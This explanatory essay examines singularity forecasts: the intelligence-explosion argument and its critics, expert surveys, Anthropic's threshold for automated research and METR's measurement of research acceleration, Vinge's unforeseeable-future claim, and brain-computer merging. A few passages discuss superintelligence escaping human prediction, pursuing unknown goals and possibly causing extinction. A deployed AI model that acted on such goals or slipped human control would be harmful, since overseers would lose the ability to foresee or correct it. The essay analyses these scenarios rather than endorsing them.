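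Economists describe this using the returns to research effort, meaning how much further improvement a given increase in research brings. These returns are the testable quantity in Good's claim. Physical limits would stop the process before it reached the infinities in the table, but anyone with the right data can check whether doubling times are getting shorter.

Walsh used the same series of halves to reach the opposite result. Suppose a machine's first redesign adds 50% to its intelligence and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence then approaches twice the original level but never passes it. The results differ because Chalmers's example halves the time between gains, while Walsh's halves the gains themselves. Both calculations are correct, so choosing between them requires evidence about research.

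In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the evidence favours sceptics of the singularity hypothesis. The hypothesis is that artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, after which our fate will depend largely on how we interact with them. He thinks such growth would be extraordinary and that nobody has offered strong enough evidence for it. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

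That figure fits the upper half of the table, even though it seems to count against an explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the last. If denser chips had done the research themselves, and had done it twice as fast after each doubling, difficulty would have grown much too slowly to prevent an explosion. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research, so measurements of chips are very little evidence of how much a better AI system speeds up the search for the next one.

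Thorstad also pointed out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. This comparison also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points goes from even odds against an opponent to about ten to one. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, and nobody knows which of these measures is the better analogue for the ability to do research.

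### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a related objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. Walsh quotes their argument that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves thought the singularity required an understanding of human cognition, and they expected what they called the "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding.

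Kurzweil answered them in the same magazine that year. He argued that the human genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. He estimated that the genome, with its repetitions removed, holds about 50 million bytes, and that perhaps half of that describes the brain. The brain contains trillions of connections, but it builds them by repeating a much smaller number of patterns, so scientists wouldn't have to understand each connection separately. He also gave examples of software that had improved even faster than hardware.

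The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short description can be extremely hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people still study the game after centuries. Neither side foresaw that developers of language models would make great progress without a detailed theory of human cognition. A brake on neuroscience therefore did little to slow them. Allen and Greaves were probably right that understanding the brain is slow work, but wrong that AI would have to wait for it. A brake could still act on AI research itself and reduce its returns.

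### Walsh's other objections

In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He disputed only the prediction of runaway growth.

He adapted an example from Vinge to show that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who infers superintelligence from the price of computing, as Kurzweil does when he counts calculations per second. It has less force against Good's argument, because his machines can already do the design work. A capable research team that completed a century's work every year would change the world without becoming any cleverer.

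Walsh also saw no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and human intelligence itself spans many levels. Defenders of the tipping point reply that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh objected that this assumes its conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that could start an explosion. Recent experience supports him on the tipping point. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI already speeds up the company's research, although the company does not think its newest released model comes close to replacing its researchers. The feedback seems to begin gradually, with no sharp change when machines reach human level.

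Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. People are also much better at learning particular skills than at learning how to learn. This was accurate when he wrote it, but AI systems now contribute a good deal to AI research, mostly by assisting people. The argument is much weaker as a result, though it will keep some force until machines can do the research alone.

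Finally, Walsh argued that intelligence has limits: physical laws constrain any machine, no amount of speed makes an undecidable problem decidable, and even a superhuman mind would find some problems too hard to solve well. These points refute infinite intelligence, which Chalmers didn't predict either. People face the same limits, and an explosion could far exceed human intelligence before reaching one. The argument would refute Good only if a limit lay close to the human level. Walsh conceded that there is no reason to think humans are near the limit, but added that there is little reason to think it must be far above them.

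### Asking AI researchers

Surveys have asked AI researchers how likely the claim is to be correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, about 300 of them considered this argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct.

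The researchers had also asked this in 2016 and 2022 and got the same median each time. Answers to related questions hardly moved either:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress within 2 years of machines that beat people at every task | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of such machines | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after such machines | 10% | 10% | 10% |
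| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after such machines | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Respondents changed their minds about dates far more than about the conditional claim. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2047. They could reasonably revise the date without revising the claim, since they could learn that AI is closer without learning what it will do afterwards. The 41–60% band is also wide enough to hide quite large changes of opinion about the claim.

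The survey records what experts believed, and these experts were not especially good forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came three years later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. A strict judge might not count it, since Alpöge guided Claude's work, but the forecast still looks much too slow.

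The question's wording is more useful than the answers because it specifies a condition, the size of the effect and a time limit. If AI systems did nearly all research and development for five years and progress did not become ten times as fast, the argument would have failed. Testing this also requires a measure of technological progress, such as productivity. On Nordhaus's figures, American productivity grew by about 1.3% a year, so growth ten times as fast would be about 13% a year, which could be checked in the national accounts. The condition is still far from being met, since it requires AI to do nearly all research in every field.

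### Anthropic's threshold

A company that watches its own research can look for the feedback loop much earlier. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company describes two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

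1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

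The policy gives an example for the first part. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Researchers who only get twice as much done each day would not achieve that.

This definition is unusually careful because it specifies a quantity and a level, and rules out easier ways of reaching that level, such as hiring more people. An explosion at one company is very unlikely without passing this threshold, so if AI took over Anthropic's research and the rate of progress never doubled, that would be strong evidence against Good's claim. Passing the threshold would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because the rate of progress can double once and then stay at the new level for years.

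The words "or expects" further weaken the threshold as a test. Zinner quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on anything its existing models had already shown. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner defends the use of expectations because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has happened, so a company that waited for them would take precautions too late. That is sensible for an alarm, but a forecast can't count as passing a scientific test. Anthropic also has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

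### METR's assessment

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As Mowshowitz quotes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

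The public evidence is mainly an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on this index have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on the method of analysis and the choice of models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 before METR added unreleased models, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed.

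Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other weaknesses that METR listed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR thought the estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more kinds of research.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to be causing the acceleration. METR was confident that computing power had not started growing faster. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) gives a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough as the other possible causes. These may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess, with considerable uncertainty, was that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

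Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and the second would be a responsible one. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it, so the public knows roughly where the gaps are. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's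 are unsure how to combine them. The public evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the public evidence that AI was the main cause.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the factor of two that its policy requires. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. The later estimate has a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, so data of this kind cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.

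### From faster research to an explosion

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In Anthropic's example, progress must reach 81-fold in a year. If computing power still triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in algorithms. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Allowing for this and for uncertainty in the other figures, Cotra estimates that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about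 ten.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, guessing that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The agreement is only weak support for the figure, because METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence and Cotra's figure depends on a simple model. If Cotra's figure is roughly right, a tenfold increase in labour has doubled progress. That is a large gain for a company, but also a sign of how strongly the need for experiments holds research back.

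This need is currently the main objection to an explosion. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for computers, electricity and clean data to test it. In the earlier table, better designers worked twice as fast, and the process sped up as long as each doubling took less than twice the work. If the supply of computers for experiments stays fixed, the square root means that twice the labour makes research only 1.4 times as fast. An explosion then needs much better returns, because the process speeds up only if each doubling takes less than 1.4 times the work.

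METR found no sign of a serious shortage of computing power, data or new ideas in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the work and it was not confident. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three links in the feedback loop and considers what the assessment shows about each:

| Link | Davidson's view after the assessment |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
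| More labour increases total research effort, even with limited computing power | Somewhat stronger, but a shortage could still appear later |
| More research effort makes AI better | A little stronger |

He thinks the doubling rules out the strictest version of O'Shei's objection, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power speeds up too. But some algorithms may show their benefits only in very large training runs, in which case faster researchers would again have to wait for hardware. The dividing line also depends on how much improvements in AI increase research labour. If a modest improvement more than doubled it, the line would rise again.

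Estimates of the returns are too uncertain to settle the question. In a 2025 model, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that each doubling of total research effort would double the quality of AI software between 0.4 and 3.6 times. In the terms of the earlier table, each doubling of quality could take from 1.2 to nearly six times as much work as the last. The range extends well to both sides of the dividing line. Davidson now finds an explosion more likely than he did before the assessment, but thinks it "could go either way".

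He also estimates that fully automated research would make AI progress two or three times as fast even if there were no explosion. METR's doubling is within that range, so it fits both views. The evidence that would separate them is whether the pace goes on rising:

| Future pace at Anthropic, compared with before October 2025 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Passes three times and keeps climbing, without faster growth in computing power | An explosion has probably begun |
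| Stays at two or three times | Better AI only just makes up for harder problems, and growth is exponential at a higher rate |
| Falls back while AI does a growing share of the research | Problems get harder faster than AI improves, and the loop is too weak for an explosion |

Cotra's extrapolation is the boldest prediction to come out of the assessment. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest projection gives superintelligence within a year, by November 2027. Mowshowitz likewise thinks a simple projection puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. A missed date would refute the simple projection but would not rule out slower explosions. The results in the second and third rows of the table would be stronger evidence against Good's claim,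 especially if they lasted for several generations of models. Outsiders would need scores for Anthropic's unreleased models to recognise any of the three results soon after it happens.

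## The claim that nothing beyond the singularity can be foreseen

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion tend to stop at the point where machines become far more intelligent than people. Vinge thought they had to stop there. In his 1993 essay, he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This horizon claim is much harder to check than the rest of the essay, which gives dates and lists signs to look for.

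### Vinge's window

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, computer networks that become intelligent, and very close links between people and computers) depend heavily on better hardware, while the biological route does not. He therefore based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computers, and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

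The thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Vinge had predicted only "the technological means" by then. On a generous reading, large neural networks and the data centres to train them could be those means, but nobody can confirm this until someone uses them to build a superhuman mind.

The window is a better test, and it has four years left. But Vinge didn't say which measure of intelligence would decide it, and "surprised" could mean that he gave a later date a 20% chance or a 1% chance. He died in 2024, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, so he can't clarify either point. He also wasn't certain that a singularity would happen. In *Singularity*, a reply to critics, Vinge (1998) ranked the possible outcomes and put "no Singularity" second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked a very sudden takeoff among finely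 distributed computer systems first, but progress since then has come mostly from very large models in data centres.

### The signs

The essay also describes what people should notice as the singularity approaches:

| Sign | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The idea of a singularity becomes commonplace | This has happened. Heads of AI companies discuss it in public |
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | This has partly happened, most clearly in programming and mathematics |
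| "True" technological unemployment arrives | Not established. People still do most paid work |
| Radical ideas become familiar within about eighteen months, instead of decades | Nobody has an agreed measure |
| Other creative people find the future as hard to imagine as science-fiction writers do | Nobody has an agreed measure |

Vinge admitted that ideas might only seem to spread faster because he was losing his imagination with age. His own idea of the singularity is a counterexample to the claim that ideas spread faster, since it took about four decades to become commonplace after he published it in 1983.

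Even the signs that have appeared are weak evidence, because cheap and useful computers would produce them without any superhuman mind. Vinge offered a better test when he asked what people would see if the singularity was *not* coming. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume. If they were right, the largest machines of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge expected that hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate its complicated design. Powerful machines would bring a golden age, but they would never "wake up", and progress would end.

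Hardware did not level off. Processor clock speeds stalled in about 2005 because of heat, but manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip. Calculations per dollar kept rising, though more slowly than Kurzweil had forecast. This counts modestly in Vinge's favour, since he had named an observation that would have counted against him. He was less careful when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. This prediction can't fail because it has no date, and it would still be true if a singularity turned out to be impossible.

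### From greater minds to an unforeseeable world

The horizon claim grew out of a problem Vinge had writing fiction. He had published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence and wanted to write a sequel about the first human to receive the same treatment. According to his account, quoted in the article *Vingean uncertainty* on the forum LessWrong, the editor John Campbell rejected his attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation would fail once humans created an intelligence greater than their own.

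His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. People predict what an agent will do by modelling it, which means working out in their own minds what it would decide.
2. Nobody can model a mind much greater than their own.
3. After the singularity, minds much greater than ours will decide what happens.
4. Therefore, nobody today can predict anything about the world after the singularity.

Chess seems to support the claim that nobody can model a greater mind. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue. If you could always predict its moves, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did.

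But a weak chess player who can't predict a stronger player's moves can still foresee who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and for either man he would predict the same move, his own guess at the best one. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it implies that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won, so a loss or a draw would count against it.

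*Vingean uncertainty* adds an imaginary program called RandomBlue to the example. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to choose each option, and RandomBlue picks at random using your odds. Your prediction for the next move is then the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You therefore know something about the result that your predictions of the separate moves don't contain.

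Yudkowsky rejects the claim that nothing can be predicted. He argues that as a mind becomes more capable, people should become less confident about what it will do but more confident that it will achieve its goals. The four-step argument fails because it assumes that people who can't predict what the mind will do also can't predict whether it will achieve its goals.

### What the chess example leaves out

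Predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he wants to win. Yudkowsky's other example also depends on knowing a goal. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive because you know where your friend wants to go. If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, this reasoning lets us predict only that it will probably succeed at something.

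Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game but knows it won't knock over the board. People can't be sure of any such limit on a superintelligence acting in the world.

*Vingean uncertainty* argues that some predictions are possible even when a mind's goals are unknown. Someone who found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so one can expect a capable mind to collect it. This reasoning supports a few broad predictions, but not detailed ones such as what daily life will be like in 2060.

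Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predicting a result without the steps is nothing special. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes. Another said that a thermostat set to 20°C lets you predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. The thermostat is a good objection to treating Kasparov as mysterious, and it also weakens the horizon claim further. If people can predict some results without working out anyone's decisions, the claim that they predict agents only by modelling them is false too.

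Some things are also unpredictable for reasons unrelated to greater minds. AI Impacts explains that in chaotic systems a small uncertainty at the start makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, although it is often still possible to predict averages. If people can't say whether it will rain on a given day in 2050, that is no evidence of a horizon, because a superintelligence couldn't say either. People can already foresee this limit on what a superintelligence could do.

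### Describing what nobody can describe

The strong form of the horizon claim also undermines the argument for it. The third step is a prediction about who will make decisions after the singularity, but if the conclusion is true, nobody can know anything about that period.

Vinge's essay has the same problem on a larger scale. It discusses human extinction, lifetimes as long as the universe, and minds that can copy and merge pieces of themselves. Much of this only lists possibilities, which is consistent with complete ignorance. But Vinge also forecasts that progress will be much faster and that a central feature of the new minds will probably be communication at widely varying speeds, including speeds far beyond speech. If the horizon claim is right, he has no grounds for these forecasts. Anyone else who holds it also has no grounds to promise abundance or immortality after the singularity,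 or to warn that extinction is likely.

Critics raised this with Vinge directly. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes inviting 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998, of whom 13 did. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) presents comments by eight contributors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the claim is that people *can't* know about the world after the singularity, which is stronger than claiming that they know little about it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate the results of their actions. It would also make much of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pointless, because that paper recommends preparing for problems such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources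 in space.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its values would determine what it made of the matter it reached. Those values would be those of its builders if the builders made no serious mistake, and Bostrom's forecast depends heavily on that condition.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which will never understand humans. He argued that goldfish can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people have general language and several sciences of the mind, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than theirs. He asked Vinge to withdraw the image of a wall across the future because he saw only the usual uncertainty.

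In his reply, Vinge weakened the horizon claim to say that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about what came afterwards, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. The weaker claim permits speculation and is much easier to believe, but it includes no measure of how understandable an advance is. Hanson (1998) quoted a message to the same mailing list in which Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge was right, said that his statements needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

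### Kurzweil and the black hole

Kurzweil also compares the singularity to a black hole, but he describes what comes after it in more detail than Vinge does. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that people will live as long as they want and that intelligence will eventually saturate the matter and energy of the universe. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he asks how people with today's brains could imagine what a civilisation performing 10⁶⁰ calculations per second in 2099 will think and do. That figure is itself a forecast for 54 years after the singularity he predicts.

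Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, gives two answers to the charge of inconsistency. The first is that seeing past an event horizon is "difficult rather than impossible". Physicists have never been inside a black hole but can reason about what is there, and he thinks people can reason about life after the singularity in the same way. His second answer is Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes should give off, which may carry information about what fell in.

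The comparison with physicists shows that reasoning past a horizon is possible but requires a well-tested theory. Physicists trust what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole because the theory has passed many tests outside. Kurzweil's equivalent is the law of accelerating returns, and its prediction that computing power would double ever faster has failed. Hawking radiation doesn't help the comparison, because nothing from 2099 reaches the present for people to study.

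Kurzweil's other answer is that the horizon exists only for some observers. *The Six Epochs* says that history will seem to rupture to people who haven't enhanced their brains. His *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) says that the metaphor captures "our inability to comprehend" the change with our present intelligence, but that people will improve their minds quickly enough to adapt. This may be true, and it is a good reply to the fear that the future will bewilder the people living in it. But it doesn't justify his forecasts, because he made them with an unenhanced brain, and a writer in 2005 may not have been able to understand the world of 2045 even if the people living in it can.

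### Could anyone measure a horizon?

Nobody can test the strong claim before the singularity. Afterwards, any survivors could check how many old forecasts came true, but a believer could dismiss the successes as luck, or say that if forecasts still work, the singularity hasn't happened. Bostrom asked Vinge about this problem: if superintelligence arrives very suddenly but its effects are predictable, was there no singularity, or was Vinge wrong about what a singularity is like? If unpredictability is part of the definition, the horizon claim is true by definition and has no factual content.

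A weaker version of the claim can be tested. It implies that people's forecasts should get much worse as AI systems take over more decisions, and Brier scores can measure the decline. If nothing could be foreseen, no human forecaster could reliably beat 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, on a set of questions where yes and no turn out to be equally common.

The chess example predicts a different pattern, in which people get worse at foreseeing what machines will do but not at foreseeing whether they will succeed. Researchers would therefore need to score two kinds of question separately. One might ask which method an AI system will use to design a drug, and the other whether the drug will pass its trials. With made-up scores for forecasts a year ahead, the results might look like this:

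| Type of question | Score now | Later, if there is a horizon | Later, if chess is a good guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI will do | 0.18 | About 0.25 | About 0.25 |
| Whether it will reach a known goal | 0.15 | About 0.25 | 0.15 or lower |

Other causes could also raise the scores. A war or a financial crisis makes forecasts worse whoever is in charge, so the researchers would need a comparison group of questions from fields where people still make the decisions. Faster progress could also make forecasts worse, even if people could still understand the changes. If progress doubles in pace, a forecast one year ahead covers about as much change as a forecast two years ahead used to, so the researchers should compare it with those older two-year forecasts.

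They would also have to decide who does the forecasting. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it makes clear that the horizon depends on the observer. People who use AI may keep making good forecasts long after unaided people have stopped. The horizon claim is about unaided people, so the study would need a group of forecasters who agree not to use AI. It would also have to start while people still make most of the decisions, or there would be no baseline.

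## Merging with machines, or being replaced by them

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machines by merging with them. Forecasters use "merge" for at least four different things:

| Meaning | What would count against a forecast of it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on devices such as phones | Nothing, because it has already happened | True of billions of people |
| Implants that read or write brain signals | The date passes and hardly anyone has one | In use, almost entirely by patients |
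| A broad link between the cortex and computers, so that people think partly with outside processors | The date passes and nobody has such a link | Nobody has one |
| Whole brain emulation, or uploading: running a detailed simulation of a particular scanned brain | The date passes without one, or researchers find that no practical level of detail reproduces a brain | Not achieved for any animal |

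### Altman's "The Merge"

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman noted that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had "already started". Phones direct what people do and when, he wrote, while social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He expected the merge to take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot.

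If using a phone counts as merging with machines, the prediction was already true when Altman made it, and nothing that happens by 2075 can disprove it. A paper diary also stores memories outside the head, so one could date the merge to the invention of writing. Altman could have made the prediction testable by choosing a measure of dependence, such as how much worse people do at everyday tasks without their phones, and a level at which dependence counts as a merge. In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) was fairly sure that the merge hadn't begun, and asked which signs would show that it had.

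Gradual processes are hard to notice, as Altman says in his defence, but people measure many of them, such as the ageing of a population, once they have agreed what to count. He was no more specific in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. The meaning of "merge" has kept broadening, and it now covers both a social media habit and brain surgery. Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, describes Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who moves a cursor with a brain implant.

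### Implants in 2026

A forecast that people will have electronic implants in their nervous systems would also be too easy to fulfill, because surgeons have already fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. A useful forecast has to specify how many people will have an implant, whether they will be healthy, and what the implant will do for them.

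Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, is the best-known company in the field. Its device records from the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms, and software turns the signals into computer commands. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays* (2026) collects the company's own figures. Three people received the implant in 2024, and 21 had it by late January 2026. The wires partly pulled out of Arbaugh's brain after his operation, but the company changed its methods and got better signals from 18 of the next 20 participants. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the number of participants has passed 30 and that the US regulator has allowed a pivotal trial, the kind of study that normally comes before approval for sale, in people severely paralysed by ALS.

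Engineers measure the speed of such a link in bits per second. Choosing between two equally likely options conveys one bit, and picking one square out of 1,024 conveys ten. For text, a common estimate is that each character of English conveys about one bit, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. On that basis the rates compare as follows:

| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
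| Neuralink participant typing 40 words a minute | About 3 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Fast typist, 120 words a minute | About 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Ordinary speech, 150 words a minute | About 13 |

The typing speed and the range for a mouse come from Tesla Mag, and the record comes from a company post quoted by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). Neuralink says the record beats most able-bodied people. The prediction that implants would let paralysed people control a cursor as well as a hand does was right, and this is a great achievement for them. But a healthy person would gain almost no speed. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes how a participant who has lost his speech can start an AI agent by thinking the words "Hey Neuralink", but most people can start one by talking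 to their phone.

Better electrodes may not raise these rates much. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that people act at about 10 bits per second in activities as different as typing and video games, although their senses take in vastly more. If the limit is how fast people decide, a link that reads decisions can't exceed it by adding electrodes. To enlarge human thought, a link would have to exchange signals with the brain before a decision forms, as Kurzweil envisions.

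### Kurzweil's nanobots

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect people's brains to the cloud. The robots would enter the brain through the capillaries, without surgery, and link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in language and planning, to simulated neurons on remote computers. He expects human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045.

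The nanobot forecast has a mechanism and a deadline, so it will have failed if nobody has such a link when 2039 ends. The forecast of a millionfold increase has a number but no unit, and possible units give very different results:

| Unit | What a millionfold increase would mean |
|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 2×10²², using Kurzweil's 1999 estimate for the brain. That is roughly 360 million of Nvidia's $999 graphics cards from 2025, for each person |
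| Speed of thought | Doing a year's thinking in 32 seconds |
| Output | 10 million bits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections |
| IQ | Nothing. The scale ranks people against one another, and the top scorer among eight billion would get about 195 |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Impossible if an ordinary person already scores more than a millionth of the maximum |

Calculations per second fit Kurzweil's other arguments best, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. Somebody who rents a data centre and controls it from a laptop can use all its computing power, yet nobody would call that person a million times as intelligent as before. Speed of thought would be a better unit because psychologists could test it, for example by timing people on problems with and without the link to a machine. Until Kurzweil chooses a unit, a supporter in 2045 could claim he was right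 by picking whichever one had gone up a millionfold.

No one has built a nanobot that can connect a human brain to a computer. It would have to reach the right place in the brain, read signals from neurons, send new signals back, communicate with a computer outside, and do all this safely for years alongside enormous numbers of others. The closest result is probably a 2025 one from Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where light from outside the skull powered them and they stimulated nearby neurons. This supports the idea that electronics can be put into a brain without surgery, but the devices did not read signals from neurons.

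Neuralink has obtained a patent on another way to build a broad link. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex. These cells would grow into the brain, and the device would read their activity with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. Wires push brain tissue aside, which limits how many a patient can have, and living cells might avoid this problem. However, a patent doesn't require a working product.

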